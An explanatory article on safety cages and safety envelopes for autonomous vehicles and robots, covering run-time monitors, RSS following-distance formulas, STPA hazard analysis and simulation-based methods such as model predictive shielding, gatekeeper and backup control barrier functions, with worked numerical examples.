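# Safety cages and safety envelopes for autonomous systems enforced by run-time simulation models

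## What are a safety cage and a safety envelope?

A safety cage is a mechanism that checks what an autonomous system is about to do and overrides any unsafe action. The cage enforces a safety envelope, which is the set of states or actions within which the system may operate freely. In a self-driving car, a simple cage might monitor the distance to the vehicle ahead and apply the brakes if the driving software fails to. The envelope is then the range of speeds and distances at which the cage does not intervene. Engineers have built such mechanisms for road vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft, robot arms and walking robots, among others.

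Safety cages have different names in different fields. In *Safe automotive software* (2011), Heckemann, Gesell and colleagues proposed "adaptive software safety cages" for driver-assistance systems, whose software they thought could be very hard or even impossible to certify. Aviation engineers mostly use the term "run-time assurance". Control theorists use "safety filter", researchers in reinforcement learning (training software by trial and error) use "shield", and researchers in formal verification (mathematically proving that a system meets its specification) use "enforcer". "Supervisor" is also used, sometimes in a narrower sense. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), it means a detector that rejects camera images unlike those a neural network learned from, and it is one part of a larger safety cage. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical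 Systems*, a 2022 tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, attributes the variety of names to independent reinvention in many fields.

Some authors use cage and envelope interchangeably. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses both terms for a simple monitor around a complex function. Distinguishing the two is useful because each can change without the other. Two cars can enforce the same minimum following distance, one by braking hard and the other by limiting how hard the software may accelerate as the gap closes.

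### The control loop

In ordinary feedback control, sensors measure the state of the machine, a controller computes a command, and actuators such as motors and brakes carry it out. A cage sits between the controller and the actuators. The primary controller, which may be a neural network, a planner or a human pilot, proposes a command, and a monitor checks it against the current state. If the command passes, it goes to the actuators unaltered. If it fails, a simpler backup policy, such as braking to a stop, takes over. The loop typically repeats many times a second.

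According to Hobbs and colleagues, the mechanism should first keep the system within its safety constraints and then, subject to that, keep the command that reaches the actuators as close as possible to the proposed one. Some cages therefore make the smallest change needed to render an unsafe command safe, while others switch to the backup policy, an arrangement engineers call the Simplex architecture. Both kinds must be able to intervene, so a monitor that only raises an alarm is not a cage. *CIPS* (2026) distinguishes run-time verification, which traditionally only watches for violations, from run-time enforcement, which acts on them.

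In an early demonstration of a simple safety cage, *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues trained neural networks to follow another car on a simulated highway by controlling the gas and brake pedals. The cage computed the time gap to the car ahead and the time to collision at current speeds. When either fell too low, the cage set a minimum amount of braking, and the car followed whichever braked harder, the network or the cage. One network was deliberately weak, with a single layer of ten neurons. Without the cage, it crashed six times in ten hours of driving, during which the car ahead made an emergency stop about once an hour. Its training data contained no emergency stops, and when one happened it would begin to slow down and then accelerate into the car in front. With the cage, it had no collisions in ten hours,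 and the cage changed 360 commands, or 14.4 seconds of driving. A larger network never triggered the cage. The test covered one hazard in one lane of a simulator, so it is weak evidence about real roads, but it illustrates how a cage can leave the driving to the network and intervene only when the car ahead gets too close.

### Why put a cage around a controller

Nobody knows how to verify a complex or learned primary controller to the required standard before use, which would be the obvious alternative to a safety cage or envelope. Commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at one in a billion flight hours. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that validating a highway driving function could take more than 6.6 billion kilometres of testing. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) argues that the problem is more fundamental than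 the amount of testing. Traditional safety engineering assumes deterministic behaviour, a well-defined operating context and a responsible human to fall back on. An emergency braking system can't fall back on a human, because it has to react faster than any human could.

A cage lets engineers base the safety proof on a smaller part of the system. If the monitor, the switch and the backup policy are simple enough to verify by established methods, the learned component is no longer on the safety-critical path, according to Rueß and Burton. Hobbs and colleagues add that the proof does not depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can update that controller without verifying the cage again.

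*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* states the condition that the monitor must be able to intervene for every way the complex component can fail. A cage that monitors only the gap ahead cannot stop a car from drifting into the next lane, so the neural network must meet the safety requirement for that failure. Cages also add hardware and software that can break. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using a cage where a simple controller would do the job, and they do not regard a cage as a substitute for having some confidence in the primary controller.

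### Constraint set and safe set

The monitor needs to check more than whether the system is breaking a safety rule right now. The states that break no rule at this moment form the constraint set. For a car driving straight at a wall, with the single rule that it must not touch the wall, this set contains every state in which the car is short of the wall, even those in which it is moving too fast to stop in time.

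Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration: 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m. At 30 m from the wall it has broken no rule, but even if it brakes as hard as it can, it will hit the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. A monitor that waits for a broken rule would not detect the problem until the car crashed.

Safety depends on a smaller set, called the safe set, which contains the states in the constraint set from which some control policy can keep the system within the rules for all future time. For this car, those are the states in which the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance. A computer can check a condition over all future time by using a property called invariance. A set is invariant under a policy if a system that starts in the set never leaves it while following that policy.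 Under full braking, the car's distance to the wall and its stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so a car that starts braking with 5 m more than its stopping distance comes to rest 5 m from the wall.

The safe set depends on what the machine can do as well as on where the obstacles are. On a wet road that allows only 2.5 m/s² of braking, the same car needs 80 m to stop before the wall. If the driver can also swerve, some states in which braking alone could not prevent a crash become safe. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "viability kernel" for the largest safe set the machine can achieve with all its available controls. A cage with one fixed backup policy usually keeps the machine within a smaller set.

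It is hard to find a safe set large enough for a robot to be useful. Finding a small one is easy, as Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in *The Safety Filter*, since a robot standing still in an unchanging room is safe as long as it never moves. The full set of safe states is usually impossible to compute, so Rueß and Burton describe safety envelopes as under-approximations, subsets of the safe states that engineers try to make as large as they can.

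Some papers use the term "envelope" more loosely. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) uses an envelope where good equations are hard to write down, and for a small rover sets simple limits on speed, position or distance from obstacles. *Safe-SDL* (2026), on laboratories in which AI runs the chemistry experiments, keeps the stricter sense and distinguishes the region of valid operation from the region in which the system is guaranteed to stay valid. A reaction vessel that is still below its temperature limit, but heating faster than its cooling can counteract, is in the first region but not the second, like the car 30 m from the wall.

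### Simulation before deployment and models during operation

Engineers can use simulation to test the design of a safety cage or run it as part of the cage, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Kuutti and colleagues trained and tested their networks in a commercial driving simulator, but their cage contained no simulation, only thresholds on two computed quantities. The simulator gave the engineers evidence about the design. It could run slower than real time, repeat a scenario with a different road surface, and simulate any number of crashes.

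A run-time model is one that the machine executes during operation to predict or judge behaviour. It starts from the state the sensors have just measured and produces a decision about the next command. For the car, the model might compute whether the car would still stop short of the wall if it accepted this command for a tenth of a second and then braked. It has to finish quickly, because at 20 m/s the car travels 2 m every tenth of a second. *Towards Enriching Design-Time Models with Evidence from Simulation and Operational Activities* (2026) describes run-time models as causally connected to the running system through feedback loops. Engineers call the model a digital twin when a stream of data from one particular machine keeps it aligned with that machine.

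If a test simulator models the brakes incorrectly, engineers may discover the error on a test track, but the same error in the run-time model will cause the cage to let through commands it should block. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) lists a related open problem, which is how to tell whether a system has left its operating envelope or the model misrepresents where the envelope is.

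Run-time models in safety cages do three jobs.

- **Predicting motion.** Given the current state and a control rule, the model computes where the machine will go. The braking calculation is the simplest example.
- **Stating which behaviour is allowed.** The cage described by Aslam and colleagues includes a component that works out, while the vehicle is driving, which actions would be acceptable in the current scene, and another that compares the vehicle's actual output with that list. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) does something similar for adaptive cruise control. Its model has five driving modes, with rules for moving between them, and the enforcer edits the stream of commands from a faulty controller until it obeys those rules.
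- **Recognising whether a situation is familiar.** A second monitor in the cage of Aslam and colleagues judges whether development and testing covered the current scene, in particular whether it contains objects unlike those in the training data. If so, the vehicle can switch from its learned perception to a simpler method based on geometry.

A model that performs one of these tasks well may not help with another. Aslam and colleagues mention a billboard with a picture of a car on it. A motion model could correctly compute the stopping distance to that car, but the vehicle would still be braking unnecessarily for a picture.

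### Computing the envelope offline or finding it online

For the car and the wall, a formula defines the safe set: a state is safe if the actual distance minus the stopping distance is not negative. Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of envelope explicit. Engineers work out the boundary before deployment, and during operation the monitor only has to evaluate a function.

The monitor uses repeated simulation to check whether the machine is inside an implicit envelope, which has no formula and whose full boundary is never computed. At each check, it simulates the backup policy from the current state over a fixed look-ahead horizon. It accepts the state if the simulated path stays in the constraint set throughout and ends in the backup set, a small set of states that engineers know in advance to be safe indefinitely under the backup policy, such as standing still in a clear place.

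Explicit envelopes are practical for machines whose state can be described with a few numbers. The standard way to compute the full safe set is to divide the space of states into a grid, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points along each axis, two variables such as distance and speed need 10,000 grid points, while six variables need a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. A small drone has twelve, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. Simplifying the model can help. The Robotarium, a laboratory where outside users upload code to drive a swarm of small robots, plans with a model simple enough that its engineers can compute the safe sets in advance.

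Simulating a single recovery manoeuvre is usually feasible for more complicated machines, even when mapping every safe state is not. It also adapts better to change, since a new obstacle or a heavier load means updating the simulation's inputs instead of recomputing the set of safe states. Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter aircraft out of dives, works this way. However, the method depends on the simulation's forecast, which Hobbs and colleagues warn can grow less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer. It also tends towards caution. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, observe that such a cage bases its safety check on whether the backup manoeuvre would work, so it may override a primary controller that would have kept the machine safe by itself.

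In practice the two approaches mix, because the backup set is itself a small explicit envelope, and enlarging it shortens the simulation. If the car's backup set contains only standstill, the monitor must simulate four seconds of braking from 20 m/s. If engineers have already shown that any car at 10 m/s or less with at least 10 m of clear road is safe, they can add those states to the backup set. The simulation can then end after two seconds, when the car has slowed to 10 m/s, if at least 10 m of clear road remain.

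## How is a hazard turned into a boundary that software can check?

For the car and the wall, the safety rule that the distance must stay above zero was already an inequality. Engineers of a real machine usually start with a vaguer rule, such as "nobody should get hurt", and have to turn it into an inequality whose terms the machine can measure many times a second.

### From an accident to an inequality

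One common method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which covers accidents caused by interactions between controllers as well as by broken parts. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the method's handbook, which defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under some set of worst-case environmental conditions. The analyst then maps which controller sends which command and asks how each command could cause a hazard. A controller might fail to send it, send it when it does harm, send it at the wrong time, or apply it for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst looks for why each of these might happen.

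Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, used this process to derive monitors for an automatic emergency brake. In their system, the brake controller sends a status signal to a separate speed controller, which should then release the throttle. One of their chains runs as follows.

| Step | Emergency-braking example |
| --- | --- |
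| Loss | Death or injury in a collision |
| Hazard | Too little distance to the object ahead |
| Unsafe control action | The brake controller sends the wrong status while it is braking |
| Constraint | Whenever the brake controller brakes, its status signal must show it |
| Measurable check | If deceleration exceeds a set threshold, the status signal must not be zero |

The first three rows are ordinary safety analysis. Software can check only the last one, which the engineers derived by asking why the throttle might stay open during braking. Other possible causes led them to other checks, such as a limit on the time between two messages on the car's internal network.

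The team tested the monitors by injecting faults into a simulated braking system. With a corrupted status signal, the car braked and accelerated at the same time, and the gap to the object ahead shrank to 1.9 m, below the required minimum of 2.4 m. The monitor at the brake controller detected the fault well before that. The monitors on the speed controller and the network missed it because both components were working as specified. In a second test, an attacker's messages delayed the sensor data, and the network monitor detected the delay before the brake controller's monitor detected its effect. This evidence is thin because it covers only two scenarios, both taken from the analysis that had produced the monitors. The monitors only detect faults, so a cage would still need a backup policy.

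STPA supplies the form of the check but not its numerical thresholds, such as how much deceleration counts as braking. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, leaves these thresholds to be calibrated by testing where a formal model cannot supply them.

### The RSS following distance

For one hazard, driving too close to the car ahead, engineers can derive the minimum safe distance. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the "duty of care" in tort law. It aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, but it does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot avoid a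 neighbour that swerves into it.

The following distance comes from a worst case. The leader suddenly brakes as hard as the rules assume it can. The follower takes some time to respond, may be accelerating throughout that time, and then brakes with at least a certain force. The gap must be large enough that it still stops behind the leader:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

- d is the minimum safe distance between the two cars (zero if the formula gives a negative number).
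- v is the follower's speed and u is the leader's speed.
- ρ is the follower's response time.
- a is the most the follower may accelerate during the response time.
- b is the least braking the follower will apply afterwards.
- B is the hardest braking the follower expects from the leader.

The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it starts to brake, the third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the leader's braking distance. If the leader is stationary and the response time is zero, only v² / (2b) remains, which is the car's stopping distance in the wall example.

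Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The follower responds in 0.5 s, accelerates by at most 2 m/s² in that time and then brakes by at least 4 m/s², while the leader brakes by at most 8 m/s². The required following distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25, or about 40.4 m. Changing any one of these assumptions changes the distance.

| Changed assumption | Required distance |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40.4 m |
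| Follower responds in 1 s | 56.5 m |
| Follower brakes by at least 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| Leader may brake by 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Leader may stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Both cars travel at 30 m/s | 79.1 m |

Most of the 40 m is needed because the formula assumes that the leader brakes twice as hard as the follower. The leader's braking is also the hardest value for the follower to determine. If the follower keeps a 40.4 m gap and the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the follower hits it at about 6 m/s in the worst case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails in this situation. Assuming a very large value for the leader's braking would avoid the problem, but the car would then have to treat every leader as if it were standing still, and traffic would not flow. The researchers therefore want regulators to set these parameters, possibly with different values for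 wet or icy roads.

Under RSS, a car whose gap has become too small must, after the response time, brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The car calculates this duty separately for each neighbouring car and obeys the strictest limit, which keeps the computation small. RSS also considers sideways distance, because otherwise every car in the next lane would trigger braking. As *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) restates the rule, a situation is dangerous only when both the lengthwise and the sideways distances are too small. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used a theorem prover to check the lengthwise rule under the same kind of assumptions about braking and response.

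Kuutti and colleagues put an early software safety cage around a driving network. Its limits varied with distance and speed, but the team set them by tuning, starting from published risk thresholds and adjusting them until the cage prevented collisions with few unnecessary interventions. The cage needed both the time gap (distance divided by the follower's own speed) and the time to collision (distance divided by the closing speed), because when two cars travel nose to tail at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite.

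Neither quantity accounts for how hard either car can brake. A fixed gap of two seconds is 40 m at 20 m/s, which is almost the same as the RSS distance above, but at 30 m/s it is 60 m, about 19 m less than the RSS distance at that speed. The collision-free result therefore also depends on an unstated assumption about the lead car, which never braked harder than 6 m/s² in the tests. The team also retrained the weak network on the cage's corrections, after which the number of commands the cage had to change in ten hours fell from 360 to 198 and the smallest time gap rose from 0.78 s to 1.15 s.

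### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Many traffic rules concern order and timing, which a single distance can't express. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, and signal temporal logic applies them to measured quantities within stated time windows. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) uses signal temporal logic to enforce Chinese traffic law on Apollo, an open-source driving system. The law forbids vehicles to pass a red light. In the formal version, whenever the light is red and a car that is not turning right is within 2 m of the stop line or junction, its speed must drop below 0.5 m/s within three seconds. The people who formalised the law added the 2 m and the three seconds to make it precise enough to check.

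REDriver sits between the module that plans the car's path and the module that carries it out. It uses the planned path and Apollo's predictions of traffic lights and other road users to compute a robustness score, which measures how far the plan is from breaking the rule. If the limit is 90 km/h and the highest planned speed is 85, the score is 5. A score of zero or less counts as a violation. For an "always" rule, the score is the lowest value at any moment.

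If the score falls below a chosen threshold, REDriver edits the plan. In one worked example, a car is approaching a light that is about to turn red, and the threshold is 10. The score is 17.17 four seconds ahead and 6.15 six seconds ahead, so the six-second point needs repair. REDriver then calculates which variable would raise the score fastest, which here is the distance to the stop line. Each extra metre adds about 0.5 to the score, so REDriver makes up the shortfall of 3.85 by moving the planned position back 7.7 m (3.85 / 0.5).

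Sun and colleagues tested Apollo at three simulated junctions that reliably caused it to break the law, with 100 runs for each setting. At the first, Apollo alone obeyed the traffic-light rules in 40 runs, and with REDriver at its best threshold it obeyed them in 99. At the second, the count rose from 18 to 96. At a busy T-junction it rose only from 45 to 55, because Apollo's emergency stop commands override the planned path. REDriver's check took under 2.5 milliseconds on average.

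A cage that is too cautious can cause the violations it is supposed to prevent. At the second junction, raising REDriver's threshold from 0.9 to 1.0 increased the share of planned paths it altered from about 4% to 43%, and the number of lawful runs dropped from 96 to 35.

These results also do not guarantee that the car will obey a rule, because the team counted a rule as enforced if the car obeyed it in more than half of the runs. By that standard REDriver enforced seven of fourteen rules, and the simulator lacked features, such as fog lights, that the other seven needed. The method assumes accurate sensor data, and it moves a point on the path without checking whether the planned speed still matches the new position. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* makes the related criticism that temporal logic is often too coarse to capture continuous motion. *FixDrive* (2025), which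 repairs driving behaviour, still uses the same rule language, with the traffic laws of China and Singapore.

### Envelopes that change with conditions

The braking values in the RSS formula depend on the road, the tyres and the load. Engineers who fix them in advance must choose between values that make a car needlessly slow on dry asphalt and values that are unsafe on ice. The alternative is to adjust the boundary while the machine is running.

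Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, designed such a boundary for two trucks that drive close together to save fuel. A person drives the first truck, and software controls the speed of the second. The team used the RSS distance. For each factor that affects it, engineers can either assume the worst value that could ever occur or measure the factor and use the worst value possible at the moment. They need to justify each assumption, for example by arguing from physics that the leading truck cannot brake harder than 9.81 m/s², and each measurement needs a monitor that is dependable enough for the hazard involved.

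The trucks combine these measurements through conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts. A ConSert is a set of logical rules stating what a system guarantees, provided that certain measurements hold and other systems keep their own guarantees. The follower guarantees safety at the shortest distance only if three conditions hold:

- The radio delay is under 300 milliseconds.
- The follower's own speed measurement is working.
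- The leader guarantees that the speed it reports is at most 2 km/h too high.

The lead truck can guarantee 2 km/h only while it has two working speed measurements, one from the wheels and one from the engine. If the wheel measurement fails, the lead truck guarantees 4 km/h and the following truck drops back. If the engine measurement fails as well, the trucks stop platooning.

The car example suggests roughly how much each condition matters, although trucks brake differently: a delay in the radio link affects the required distance much more than a speedometer error does. Adding 300 milliseconds to the response time lengthens the distance by 9.6 m, while overstating the leader's speed by 2 km/h adds 1.4 m and overstating it by 4 km/h adds 2.7 m.

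A ConSert is the run-time part of a larger record called a Digital Dependability Identity. That record links each safety claim about a system to the evidence for it and to what the system needs from other systems. According to *WAP* (2021), experts or authorised bodies should check and issue a ConSert before use, as they would an ordinary certificate, and the machines then work out during operation which of its variants applies. The platooning study is a worked design and reports no driving trials.

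A more recent approach, *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), sets the boundary using a vision-language model, which interprets images and answers in text. Every two seconds, the model labels the road surface, weather and light. Fixed rules turn the labels into friction and visibility values, which set the RSS-based limits for a controller that runs 20 times a second. In simulation, the car completed every trial, including on snow, and outperformed a conventional controller. But the limits depend on accurate labels, and the model can label the surface only as dry, wet or snowy, not icy. A labelling error by the neural network also changes the boundary itself, whereas the ConSerts chose between levels that engineers had analysed beforehand.

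### Can a series of safe steps still end in failure?

All of these boundaries concern the next few seconds of driving. A command can satisfy all of them and still make the journey impossible to complete, for instance by sending the vehicle past a checkpoint it has to visit or by using fuel it will need later.

The monitor in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) simulates several steps ahead before accepting a command from the mission planner. It checks that the vehicle would drive safely and could still reach its checkpoints and goal, avoid restricted areas and stay within its fuel budget. If any simulated step fails these checks, a fallback controller slows the vehicle and keeps it in its lane.

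Each method ran 108 times in a simple highway simulator with faulty mission commands injected. Without a monitor, the vehicle completed 44% of missions. A conventional cage that checked only driving safety detected none of the mission faults, and completion stayed at 44%. The new monitor detected 59% of the faults and raised completion to 73%. A monitor that checked the mission rules against only the current state detected 41% of the faults, but completion stayed at 44% because it usually intervened too late. Late intervention is also the problem with the car 30 m from the wall.

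The completion rate rose from 52% with a look-ahead of one step to 72% with four, then levelled off. On missions without faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, depending on the look-ahead. In all 30 failures that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback had taken over but did not prevent the failure, often in dense traffic.

### Hazards that nobody wrote down

The conventional cage in that experiment also shows the main weakness of the whole approach. It worked as specified, but it missed every mission fault because its specification didn't include checkpoints or fuel. Rueß and Burton use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. They expect some relevant conditions to be unknown in advance in an open environment such as a public road.

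Systematic analysis finds hazards that engineers would otherwise miss. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The paper argues that without a systematic method, engineers can't be highly certain that they have found every significant risk. A systematic analysis can still miss hazards, so the resulting list may be incomplete.

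*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) provides some evidence of how much the list of hazards depends on the analyst. When language models from five vendors carried out standard STPA on three hardware systems, the thoroughness of their analyses differed by more than a factor of three. One analysis in the paper has 15 hazards, 156 unsafe control actions and a constraint for every one of them, but the software fills in that chain automatically, so the lack of gaps doesn't show whether the analysis missed a hazard. Human analysts may vary less or more than these models.

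Newer end-to-end systems, which learn to drive as a whole, have fewer internal signals with a clear meaning, so there are fewer places to put a check like the one on the brake controller's status. *UniSTPA* (2025) notes that earlier STPA studies of self-driving mostly examined separate modules of conventional systems, and that comprehensive analysis of end-to-end systems was lacking.

Engineers can reduce the risk by listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden, so that the cage blocks anything they did not consider. Rueß and Burton's definition of the envelope as a set of known safe states works this way. But the cage can only apply such a list to quantities it measures. If it measures only distance and speed, it cannot distinguish a dry road from an oily one and will allow the same driving on both. Some cages therefore add a separate monitor for unfamiliar scenes.

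## How does a simulation decide whether a command is safe?

The RSS following distance comes from a formula. Where engineers have no formula for the boundary of the safe states, a cage can test individual states by simulating the backup policy from each one.

### The implicit safe set

The states that pass this test form the implicit safe set. In the definition that Hobbs and colleagues give, it is

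S = { x : φ(t; x) is in C for every t from 0 to T, and φ(T; x) is in B }

- x is the state being tested.
- φ(t; x) is the state the machine reaches after following the backup policy for t seconds from x.
- C is the constraint set and B is the backup set.
- T is the look-ahead horizon.

In words, the backup policy must break no rule on the way and must end in the backup set.

The simulation covers only a few seconds, but the machine must stay safe indefinitely. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) proves that the finite check is enough. The cage checks the path directly up to the end of the simulation. From then on, the machine is in the backup set, where no state breaks a rule, and the backup policy keeps it there. For example, if the simulated car ends up stationary in a clear place, the cage doesn't need to simulate any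 further.

The endpoint condition is essential because a collision can happen after the simulation ends. In a one-second simulation, the car that starts 30 m from a wall at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² covers 17.5 m without touching anything, but it would hit the wall a second later. The simulation fails the endpoint condition because the car is still moving at 15 m/s after one second and so is not in the backup set.

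A backup set can include states in which the vehicle is moving. In *gatekeeper*, Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022) consider a drone that traces the edge of a wildfire. Hovering is unsafe because the fire spreads, so their backup policy flies the drone directly away from the fire, faster than the fire can advance. The backup set contains the states in which the drone is far enough away and already retreating fast enough, so the set moves outwards with the fire. The proof assumes that the drone's sensors correctly identify which places are safe now and which will be safe later.

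### One cycle of the check

Each time the primary controller proposes a command, the cage goes through four steps:

1. It reads the current state and the proposed command.
2. It predicts the state the machine would reach by carrying out the command until the next check.
3. It simulates the backup policy from that predicted state.
4. It passes the command on if the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in the backup set. Otherwise it applies the backup policy.

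Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m from an obstacle, and its cage checks commands every half second. The backup policy is to brake at 5 m/s². The primary controller requests an acceleration of 2 m/s², then requests the same again.

| | First request | Second request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current speed | 20 m/s | 21 m/s |
| Distance to the obstacle | 60 m | 49.75 m |
| Distance covered while accelerating | 10.25 m | 10.75 m |
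| Distance covered while braking afterwards | 44.1 m | 48.4 m |
| Total distance needed | 54.35 m | 59.15 m |
| Decision | Accept | Refuse |

After the refusal, the car needs 44.1 m to brake to a stop from 21 m/s. If the brakes stay on, it stops 5.65 m short of the obstacle, as in the first simulation, because it is carrying out the manoeuvre that the cage simulated half a second earlier. The cage therefore never has to find an escape when it refuses a command, because it already has one from the last command it accepted.

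*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) uses induction to prove that the backup policy will keep working. The proof assumes that the backup policy would succeed from the current state. If it would also succeed after the proposed command, the cage accepts the command. If it would not, the cage applies the backup policy now, and a machine partway through a successful recovery can complete it. In both cases the backup works from the next state, and the same reasoning applies to every state after that. The proof holds only if the machine starts in a state from which the backup works and the model is right, since a car with weaker brakes than the model assumes might not stop in time.

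Equation 23 in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues could mislead anyone implementing such a cage, because its inequality appears to be reversed. The accompanying explanation describes a simpler rule that applies the backup policy whenever the machine gets close to the boundary of the safe set. But the equation activates the backup when h(x) ≥ ε, where h(x) is zero on the boundary and positive inside the safe set, and ε is a small margin. Taken literally, this would brake the car when it is well inside the safe set and release the brakes near the edge. The condition should presumably be h(x) ≤ ε. Equation 24, the simulation-based version, likewise lists the conditions for being safe where it should list the conditions for intervening. The tutorial's step-by-step algorithms have the logic the right way round.

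### Model predictive shielding

The four-step cycle is essentially model predictive shielding, which Bastani designed for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The cage runs the simulation for at most a fixed number of steps. It accepts the command as soon as the simulated machine enters the backup set, and refuses it if the machine breaks a rule or the steps run out first. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of simulation steps. If the cage runs out of time, it can safely refuse the command because the backup from the current state is already known to work.

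Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart with a pole balanced on top. A neural network had learned to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. Its training runs lasted 200 steps, and in tests of that length it kept the pole within the limit without shielding. In runs of 1,000 steps, the network alone was almost never in a safe state, while the shielded version always was. In the shorter runs, the cart did not travel as far with shielding as without it. Bastani assumed that the equations of motion were known, so the result does not cover errors in the model.

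### The gatekeeper algorithm

Shielding considers a single plan, in which the machine carries out the command for one interval and then switches to the backup. The gatekeeper algorithm considers many plans with different switching times. One might follow the primary controller for 0.1 s before switching, another for 0.2 s, and so on up to a limit. If a plan passes the safety check, the machine commits to it. At the next check it looks for a newer plan, and if none passes, it continues with the current one, which ends in the backup set.

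In the original version, the algorithm picks the plan with the latest switch. Agrawal and Panagou generalise this to picking the plan that deviates least from what the primary controller would have done, using a measure of deviation that the engineer chooses. A plan deviates only after its switch, and its measured deviation is an upper limit on how much worse it is than the best possible plan. The machine can calculate this limit while running.

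The search takes little computation because it varies only one number, the switching time. A predictive safety filter instead uses an optimiser to design the recovery path. Bastani describes an early version, model predictive safety certification. It accepts a command if the optimiser can find a recovery plan from the state the command would lead to, and otherwise follows the plan it already has for the current state. The optimiser can find recoveries that a fixed backup policy would miss. For machines with complicated dynamics, however, the optimisation can be slow, or can fail even when a safe path exists.

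Agrawal and Panagou compared gatekeeper with full path optimisation on three simulated vehicles flying in formation among 24 zones they had to avoid. The optimiser took 302.65 s of computing time over the whole flight, and some vehicles still entered the zones. Gatekeeper took 3.61 s, and no vehicle entered a zone. But the set-up favoured gatekeeper because its backup set was the leader's path, which a separate planner had already made safe in about 13 s. On a task without a known safe path nearby, the engineers would first have to find another backup set.

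### Backup control barrier functions

Shielding and gatekeeper switch between two controllers, whereas a backup control barrier function limits the command gradually. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) is a tutorial on the method that starts with a braking example much like the car and the wall.

The method uses a number h, the smallest safety margin anywhere along the simulated backup path, including the margin by which the path ends inside the backup set. For the car, h is the distance that would be left after braking to a stop:

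h = d − v² / (2b)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and b is the braking rate. The cage lets h shrink, but only at a rate that falls to zero as h does. In the simplest form, the rule is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. Because h can shrink only slowly when it is small, it never becomes negative.

If the car accelerates at a, then h changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b). Substituting this into the rule gives a limit on the acceleration:

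a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

In the example, the car starts with d = 60 m and v = 20 m/s, so h is 20 m. With α = 1 per second, the limit is 5 × (20/20 − 1) = 0, so the cage would hold the car at 20 m/s. With α = 2, the limit is 5 m/s², and the request for 2 m/s² would go through unchanged. As h approaches zero, the limit approaches −5 m/s², which is full braking. A larger α therefore makes the cage intervene later and more forcefully. Shielding has no such setting, and it allowed the full 2 m/s² and then braked as hard as it could half a second later.

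Most machines have no formula for h, so the cage computes it by simulation. It also computes how each point on the simulated path would move if the current state changed slightly. It uses these sensitivities to turn the rule into limits on the command, one for each point on the path and one for the endpoint. The cage then finds the permitted command closest to the proposed one with a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation that computers solve quickly.

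Chen and colleagues prove that the limits always leave at least one permitted command while h is zero or more, because the backup command satisfies them all. A machine that follows the backup policy stays on the path the cage has just simulated, so the margins at the points along that path do not shrink. Barrier functions without a backup lack this guarantee. In the formation test by Agrawal and Panagou, a cage that used such functions let vehicles enter the zones they were supposed to avoid.

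| | Shielding | gatekeeper | Backup control barrier function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the cage chooses | Accept or refuse | When to switch to the backup | The command itself |
| What it checks | One plan, which switches after one interval | Many plans with different switching times | How fast the margins on the backup path would shrink |
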